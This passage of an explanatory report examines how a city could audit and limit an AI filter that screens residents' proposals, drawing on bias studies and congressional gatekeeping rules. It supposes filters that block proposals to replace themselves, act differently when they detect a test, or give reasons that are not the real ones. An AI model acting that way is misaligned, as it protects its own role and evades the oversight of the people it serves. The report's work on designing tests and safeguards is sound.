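In most pairs, both candidates get the same answer, which provides no evidence about bias. The researchers therefore used McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs with different answers. If b is the number of pairs in which only the white candidate succeeds and c is the number in which only the Black candidate does, the test statistic is (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c). With no bias, b and c should be about equal, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. For GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, b was 953 and c was 443, so the statistic was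 about 186. The model invited white candidates 2.1 percentage points more often than Black candidates.

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, although two of those results weren't significant after correcting for testing many models. Gender bias changed similarly, from favouring men to mostly favouring women. An audit of one model is therefore a poor guide to its successor, and a city should repeat its tests whenever it changes the model behind its filter.

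Gao and colleagues used only one set of instructions, so their results might not hold under others. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reviews evidence that models' answers depend on the wording of the prompt and, when they compare two candidates, on which comes first. In one audit it cites, covering hiring, lending and medical triage, ties and order preferences were as large as the demographic effects the researchers wanted to measure. Anyone who asks a filter to compare two proposals should therefore present them in both orders.

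Paired tests can also measure competence without waiting for the members' verdicts. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) took a résumé that met a job's requirements and added qualifications to make a better version or removed some to make a worse one. A good screener should always choose the better of two such résumés. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 96% of the time, and larger, newer models generally did better. But when the candidates were equally qualified, models often picked one instead of declaring a tie.

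A city could similarly remove the budget from a good proposal and see whether its filter detects the omission. But a filter might pass every such test on park proposals and still block popular proposals on rents. To look for steering, the city has to change something that the filter or its owner might have a stake in. It could submit a proposal to replace the software that handles parking permits and an otherwise identical one to replace the software that screens proposals. If the filter consistently passes the first and rejects the second, it may be protecting its own role. Proposals with the same wording can still differ in merit, so the city would also need to know how the assembly would vote on each.

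### Comparing several filters

Running a second filter on the same proposals gives the city some idea of where to look for mistakes. Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues (2026), in *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding*, did this with 959 proposals to a national funding programme in India. One filter used a language model, and the other looked for keywords that people had chosen to match the programme's priorities. The researchers already knew which of the proposals a committee had chosen for peer review.

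| | Keyword filter | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals rejected | 589 | 715 |
| Rejected, but advanced by the committee | 68 | 175 |
| Missed-approval rate | 12% | 24% |
| Recall | 79% | 46% |

The language model missed more than half of the 323 proposals that the committee advanced. This doesn't show that language models are worse at screening in general. The researchers deliberately made theirs strict, with rules that excluded proposals containing certain phrases, and they judged both filters mainly on the proposals' stated objectives. Advancing to peer review is also much easier than winning a grant. Because the results aren't broken down by topic, they show how often the filters erred but not whether those errors steered decisions.

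The two filters disagreed on 314 proposals. A funder without the committee's verdicts could have asked people to read just those and found many of the mistakes, but might have missed some. Both filters rejected another 495 proposals, and the published totals are consistent with the committee having advanced anywhere from none to 68 of these. A city that compares filters should therefore also have people read a sample of the proposals that all the filters reject.

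This is particularly important when the filters come from the same company and may share mistakes. Bommasani and colleagues found that 4% of the people who applied for ten positions were recommended for none of them, more than expected by chance. In a large earlier study of ordinary employers, the share of applicants rejected by every employer was close to what independent decisions would produce.

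Another approach is to give each filter a random half of the proposals. Suppose the assembly adopts 120 of the proposals that the first filter passes and 70 of those that the second passes. Because the split is random, each half should contain about the same number of proposals that the assembly would adopt if it saw them. The second filter must therefore have blocked about 50 more of these than the first, even though nobody knows how many either filter blocked. D'Amour explains a general version of this result, which lets researchers compare the errors of two decision systems without seeing what would have happened in the rejected cases.

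*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that one decision-maker might have let through a case that another rejected. This helps only if the decision-makers apply different rules, so two copies of the same filter would add nothing.

A city can also compare its filter with having no filter, or with its old process. *Better Together* (2025) randomly assigned 34,493 applicants for one programming job to either a process with an AI interview or the ordinary one. Recruiters then chose a shortlist of 35 from each group. Only about a quarter of the people invited to the AI interview completed it. A city that checked only a sample of the AI's rejections would miss the effect of such dropouts, which a comparison of the whole process includes. This would matter if the city's paperwork puts residents off.

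A comparison can show that a filter changes decisions without showing whether the change is an improvement. Stanford University's programme ran its AI alongside its usual process and found that the AI would shortlist slightly different projects, possibly affecting some fields or methods more than others. It concluded that telling bias apart from better decisions was very complex. A full review of the projects on which the two shortlists disagree would help to settle the question, provided the reviewers did not know which process had chosen each project.

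### What the tests can miss

A filter might behave differently when it detects a test. A general-purpose model that receives two nearly identical proposals could recognise them as a paired test and treat them equally, then go back to favouring one side. Testers can make the test harder to detect by altering real proposals and submitting the two versions weeks apart.

Sampling rejected proposals is harder to game because the city draws the sample after the filter has made its decisions. The filter can't treat those 50 proposals differently, so it can do well only by screening fairly throughout the period. But if the filter has access to the sampling dates, or its owner knows them, good results from one month may not apply to the next.

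Small samples can miss rare but important blocks. Suppose five of the 500 rejected proposals would have replaced the filter. A random sample of 50 has a 59% chance of including none of them. Even if the assembly adopted nothing from the sample, the true missed-approval rate could be nearly 6%, or about 29 proposals. The Future Society/IEEE's *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* recommends sampling 6,000 documents to check what a keyword search has excluded, but warns that when relevant documents are extremely rare, even the largest manageable sample may be too small. The city would do better to read every rejected proposal on the few subjects where steering would do the most harm.

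A sample of rejected proposals leaves out those that people never submitted because an earlier rejection had discouraged them. Trattner and LaRosa cite a 2018 study of Dutch researchers whose grant applications had scored just above or just below the cut-off. Over the next eight years, those just above it received more than twice as much further funding as those just below it, partly because the researchers who missed out were less likely to apply again.

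## Rules that limit a gatekeeper

Tests can show a city that its filter withholds popular proposals, but they don't bring those proposals to a vote. Legislatures have tried several rules to keep a gatekeeper's decision from being final, and some suit an AI filter better than others.

### A veto instead of a gate

One option is to replace the gate with a veto, which Crombez and colleagues proved leaves nobody worse off.

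Suppose again that the median member's favourite policy is 0 and the gatekeeper's is 0.3, and that the status quo is 0.5. If the gatekeeper has a gate, it keeps policy at 0.5, which is closer to its favourite than 0 is. If it has a veto instead, the members know that it will reject any policy more than 0.2 from its favourite, so they adopt 0.1. The gatekeeper likes 0.1 as much as 0.5, and the median member likes 0.1 far better.

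The same reasoning works for any status quo. If the gatekeeper would have opened the gate, it prefers 0 to the status quo, so it will also accept 0 when it has a veto. If it would have kept the gate shut, the status quo would have remained. With a veto, the members will replace the status quo only with a policy they like better, and the gatekeeper will reject any policy it likes less than the status quo.

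The veto doesn't help when the status quo lies between the two favourites. If the status quo is 0.2, for example, the members want to move policy down and the gatekeeper wants to move it up, so nothing changes. Across the 1,000 issues in the worked example, the veto improves the result on 150 of the 300 that the gatekeeper would have blocked. The average outcome falls from 0.09 to 0.045, while the gatekeeper's average distance from its favourite stays at 0.255.

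This argument treats the body as though every member agreed with the median member. A member whose preferred policy is 0.5 loses when policy moves to 0.1, even though a majority gains.

A veto is a poor substitute for an AI filter because the members would still have to read all 1,000 proposals before the AI could object to any decision. They would also have to know what the AI would accept. If they thought its favourite policy was 0.28, they would offer 0.06, the AI would reject it, and policy would stay at 0.5 unless they tried again. A filter that drops proposals because of their writing style has no favourite policy to bargain over.

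### Gates that no rule creates

Crombez and colleagues found few written gatekeeping rights, but a gatekeeper can block proposals without one. Almost twenty years earlier, Shepsle and Weingast had accepted that the powers of congressional committees were "nowhere" in the rules "carved in granite", and that a majority could always take a bill away from a committee. They asked why majorities so rarely did. Part of the answer came from James Bryce, who wrote in 1893 that few bills interest "an impatient and over-burdened assembly" enough for it to take on more work.

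Committees can also punish people who challenge them. Senator James Buckley of New York once tried to shrink a bill full of local water projects by offering fifty amendments, each removing a project from a different state. The committee's chairman supported only the one that removed New York's project, and the Senate approved that amendment.

An AI filter can't take revenge like this. But the members of a city's assembly are at least as overburdened as Bryce's legislators, so the filter can block proposals even if its written rules don't allow it to reject any.

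### Letting members force a vote

Members of the US House can use a discharge petition to get past its gatekeepers. A member files the petition to take a bill, or a special rule for debating it, away from the committee that has it. If 218 members sign, a majority of the 435 seats, the motion to discharge the committee goes on a calendar. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Discharge Procedure in the House*, a signer can announce the motion after at least seven legislative days, and the Speaker must then schedule it within two more. The House votes on the motion before it votes on the bill.

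For most of its history, the House's discharge procedure rarely produced a law. An older count in the Congressional Research Service's *The Discharge Rule in the House* begins in 1931, when the rule took its present form. By the time of that count, members had filed 563 petitions, and 47 had received enough signatures. The House voted for discharge 26 times and passed 19 of the measures. Two became law, and two others changed the House's own rules. These figures leave out some of the petitions' influence, since Wolfensberger notes in *The Hill* that the House considered the subjects of another 42 petitions by other means.

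Petitions have done much better recently. The Washington Examiner's *How the 'discharge petition' is frustrating House leadership* (2026) reported in June that members had filed 23 petitions in the Congress that began in 2025. Eight had reached 218 signatures, and six of the measures had passed the House. At least two more petitions reached 218 later in the year.

The best-known petition forced a vote in November 2025 on releasing the Justice Department's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The bill passed the House by 427 to 1 and became law. ABC News' *House overwhelmingly passes 2nd Epstein files transparency bill* (2026) reports that, after another petition, the House voted 419 to 4 on 1 December 2026 to pass a second bill, which would let survivors and others sue over withheld files.

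The Major Richard Star Act, a bill to let more combat-injured veterans collect both full retirement pay and disability benefits, had stalled for years. Its discharge petition reached 218 signatures in September 2026, just before the House left for the midterm elections (Roll Call, *Veterans benefit bill gets 218 signatures on discharge petition*, 2026). In November the House passed the bill 392 to 18 (Bureaucracy Times, *The Star Act Passes 392 to 18*, 2026).

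At least 209 members who hadn't signed the first Epstein petition voted for the bill, and at least 174 who hadn't signed the Star Act petition voted for that bill. Some may have wanted these bills all along but avoided signing because, as The Fulcrum argues, a signature openly defies the party's leaders and invites retaliation. Others may have opposed a bill until they had to vote on it in public. Either way, the number of members willing to challenge a gatekeeper can be a poor guide to how many will vote for the proposal.

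Other petitions led to rolls that cartel theory expects a majority party to prevent. In June 2026 the House voted 230 to 193 to pass a bill that would speed up negotiations between employers and new unions. The House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of June 9, 2026* (2026) shows that 192 Republicans voted against it and 20 for it. The Washington Times (2026) reported that a few days earlier, 18 Republicans joined nearly all the Democrats to pass aid for Ukraine and sanctions on Russia by 226 to 195. The petition for that bill took about a year to get the signatures it needed.

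These votes count against Cox and McCubbins's assumption that forcing a vote usually takes too much effort. But the effort depends heavily on the size of the majority. Bloomberg Government's *Forced House Votes Take Off as Rank-and-File Flex Their Power* reported 219 Republicans and 214 Democrats in the House, so four Republicans could complete a petition that every Democrat had signed. The average majority from 2001 through 2020 was 237 seats, according to Exiled Policy's *The Discharge Petition Process Is a Way to Break the Legislative Logjam*, so the minority would typically have needed about 20 defectors.

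A bill that gets past one gatekeeper may still be stopped by another. By June 2026, only the first Epstein bill of the six had become law, because each also needed Senate approval and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Leaders can also weaken the petition procedure. Axios' *Mike Johnson gets bypassed more than any past speaker* (2026) reports that Speaker Johnson briefly floated rule changes to make petitions harder, and that he effectively shut down one on proxy voting for new parents after it had succeeded. But a petition can also work as a threat. When two reached 218 signatures in 2024, leaders allowed votes on the bills without completing the discharge process, and both became law.

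A city could copy the petition and make it much easier to use. Suppose any five of the assembly's 100 members can force a vote on a rejected proposal, and each member may sign five petitions a year. A small group could then get a vote without first winning over a majority, and the assembly would hold at most 100 extra votes a year.

However, members can't petition for a proposal they have never heard of. In the House they can read any bill a committee is holding, and the Clerk of the House publishes a list of petitions, showing who filed each one and which bill it concerns. A city should at least tell authors when the filter rejects their proposals, so they can ask a member for help.

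Another congressional procedure suggests a way to find proposals whose authors have no such contacts. Just Security's *The Epstein Files and the Seven Member Rule* describes a rule that a minority in Congress can use to seek information from the government. In a city, any seven members could have the right to see everything the filter rejected on a subject they choose. They could use this right if, for example, the shortlist contained nothing on rents, even if they hadn't heard of a particular proposal.

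### A vote on every proposal

Colorado's GAVEL amendment goes further by guaranteeing every bill a committee vote, and every bill the committee approves a floor vote, so nobody can block a bill by doing nothing. The drawback is that the votes take time.

If the city's assembly spends 15 minutes on each of 1,000 proposals, it needs 250 hours, or more than 31 eight-hour days. If it divides into ten committees of ten members, each committee can review 100 proposals in 25 hours. If the committees together approve 200, the full assembly needs another 50 hours to consider them, so each member spends 75 hours in all.

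Committees can still block popular proposals, because a committee's ten members don't always have the same mix of views as all 100. Suppose 60 of the 100 members support a proposal, and the city assigns members to committees at random. If the proposal needs five votes to move on, there is a 15% chance that the committee blocks it. If it needs three, the chance falls to about 1%.

The lower threshold also lets through more proposals that will lose. A proposal that only 30 members support has a 14% chance of getting five committee votes but a 63% chance of getting three. The city has to decide how many hours of debate on losing proposals it will accept to save one popular proposal.

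An AI system could still help under this rule by grouping similar proposals or checking their budgets. But if the members have only 15 minutes and rely on its summaries, those summaries may determine which proposals they take seriously.

### Choosing who holds the gate

A body can also keep a gatekeeper but choose one who shares its views and so has little reason to block proposals it wants. State legislative chambers may achieve this when all their members vote on committee seats.

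For an AI filter, the equivalent is to let the assembly choose the software and its instructions by vote, and to repeat that vote whenever the assembly's membership changes.

Choosing good instructions is hard because a rule that looks neutral can still favor one side. The members could instead judge 100 old proposals and then run several filters on them. They would choose the filter that rejected the fewest proposals they liked, though it might not work as well on new subjects.

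Heese's *Referenda and Partial Commitment in Policy Making* studies the opposite arrangement, in which voters act as the gatekeeper. A large group answers a yes-or-no question, and the answer limits which policies a decision-maker can choose. The most reliable version lets the group authorise or block an extreme policy and otherwise leaves the choice to the decision-maker. For example, residents might vote on whether the city may consider abolishing rent limits and leave the details to officials. If an AI replaced the officials, it would no longer control which policies could be considered, but it would have much more power over the final decision.

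### Several filters

A city can use several filters and send the members any proposal that at least one filter accepts. In the left-to-right model, this works well if the filters lean in opposite directions. A filter at 0.3 blocks changes to policies between 0 and 0.6, while one at −0.3 blocks changes to policies between −0.6 and 0. These ranges don't overlap, so every proposal to change a policy inside one of them gets past the other filter and reaches the members.

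Adding a second filter that leans the same way achieves nothing in this model. Gatekeepers at 0.3 and 0.5 both block changes to any policy between 0 and 0.6, the same range the first blocks alone. The range also depends on how the filters are combined. If a proposal needed approval from both the gatekeeper at 0.3 and the one at −0.3, together they would block changes to every policy between −0.6 and 0.6, which is 60% of the issues.

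At the "la Caixa" Foundation, any one of three models can keep a proposal from being flagged, but the models may share a bias. A city would do better with filters from different companies, or with instructions written by people who disagree. For example, landlords' and tenants' groups could each choose a filter.

Passing every proposal that at least one filter accepts makes the shortlist longer. If two filters each pass half the proposals and their choices are unrelated, together they pass 75%, and three such filters pass almost 88%. To keep the total at half, two filters would each have to pass only about 29%. With Nagarajappa and colleagues' two filters, this rule would have sent reviewers 464 of the 959 proposals, compared with 370 for the keyword filter alone.

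### Publishing rejections and releasing some at random

The easiest remedy may be to publish every rejected proposal with the reason for rejecting it. Authors could then add a missing budget, and journalists or campaigners could look for patterns in the rejections that no member has time to find. A public list would also make petitions possible.

A language model can give a plausible reason for rejecting a proposal that doesn't match what drove its decision. If the filter rejects a proposal for lacking a budget, and the author adds one and resubmits, a second rejection for a new reason suggests that the first may not have been the real one. Publishing detailed reasons also teaches people how to write for the filter, which may help people with the most time more than it helps the best ideas get through.

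Appeals give authors a second judge, who should be a person and shouldn't know why the AI rejected the proposal. But appeals can introduce bias even when the filter is fair. Suppose the filter wrongly rejects 20 popular proposals by landlords and 20 by tenants. The landlords' associations appeal against all 20 rejections, while busy tenants appeal against five. If four in five appeals succeed, the landlords recover 16 proposals and the tenants four.

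Random release gives every rejected proposal the same chance of reaching the assembly's members, no matter who complains. If the city sends them 50 of the 500 rejected proposals each year, as it would for a sampling test, that chance is 10%. A filter that protects its own role by rejecting a proposal to replace it can then no longer reliably block that proposal. If residents resubmit it every year, it has a better than even chance of reaching the members within seven years.

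Random release rescues few proposals, since nine in ten rejections still stand each year. Its main value is that the filter's owner can't choose which rejections the members will see.

Restoring proposals can also do harm when members choose one winner from a list. In the vote on the empty site, restoring a deleted garden plan would split the garden vote again and let the car park win. A city that restores options should therefore use a voting rule that elects the Condorcet winner when there is one.

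### Floods, harmful proposals and limited hours

There are good reasons to keep some kind of gate. In a legislature, only members can introduce bills, which limits how many committees must consider under a rule like GAVEL. A city that accepts proposals from everyone has no such limit. If AI writing tools raised the number of proposals from 1,000 to 10,000, each of the ten committees would need 250 hours instead of 25.

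Reading every rejected proposal would become impossible too. At 12 minutes each, 500 rejected proposals take 100 hours to read, but 9,500 would take 1,900 hours if the shortlist stayed at 500. Reading a random sample of 50 would still take ten hours, but each rejected proposal's chance of release would fall from 10% to about 0.5%. Somebody could also submit hundreds of copies of one proposal to improve its chances in the draw.

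The city could limit each resident to two proposals a year, or require a few signatures from neighbours. Both rules would also screen out some proposals. A signature requirement is easy to meet for an association with a mailing list and hard for someone new to the city, but at least residents can see it and argue about it.

Some proposals should stay off the agenda, such as one that accuses a named neighbour of a crime or one that explains how to break into the city's computers. Publishing them would do the damage that the filter should prevent. It is also risky to use several filters and forward every proposal that at least one of them accepts. If each of three filters independently misses 5% of harmful proposals, about 14% will get past at least one.

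A separate check for harm would avoid this problem if its criteria were narrow and a person reviewed each removal. The city could publish the number of removals and let a few members read the removed proposals in private. Without these safeguards, the check could become a new way to block unwelcome ideas. For example, a filter might classify a proposal to replace that filter as a security risk.

Gatekeepers can also stop a body from voting for benefits before it decides how to pay for them. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told the Washington Examiner that committees "do hard work" and urged members to go through them. The Star Act had stalled because of its cost, which Roll Call put at about $11 billion. The House passed it by a huge margin, but the argument over who should pay moved to the Senate. A city that makes it easy to force votes should require a budget with each proposal, or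 council members may approve more than the city can afford.

| Remedy | Main cost | What it leaves unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Veto instead of a gate | Members must read every proposal | Changes to policies between the members' favourite and the gatekeeper's |
| Members can force a vote | Time to gather signatures, and possible retaliation | Proposals that no member has heard of |
| A vote on every proposal | 75 hours per member in the example, and far more in a flood | Popular proposals that an unrepresentative committee votes down |
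| Members choose the filter | Testing filters again whenever the members or the software change | Proposals on subjects that the tests didn't cover |
| Several filters, any of which can pass a proposal | A longer shortlist, with more harmful proposals on it | Proposals that every filter rejects |
| Published rejections and appeals | Reviewers' hours, and more writing aimed at the filter | People who don't appeal or who never submit a proposal |
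| Random release | Members' time on weak proposals | Most of the rejected proposals in any one year |
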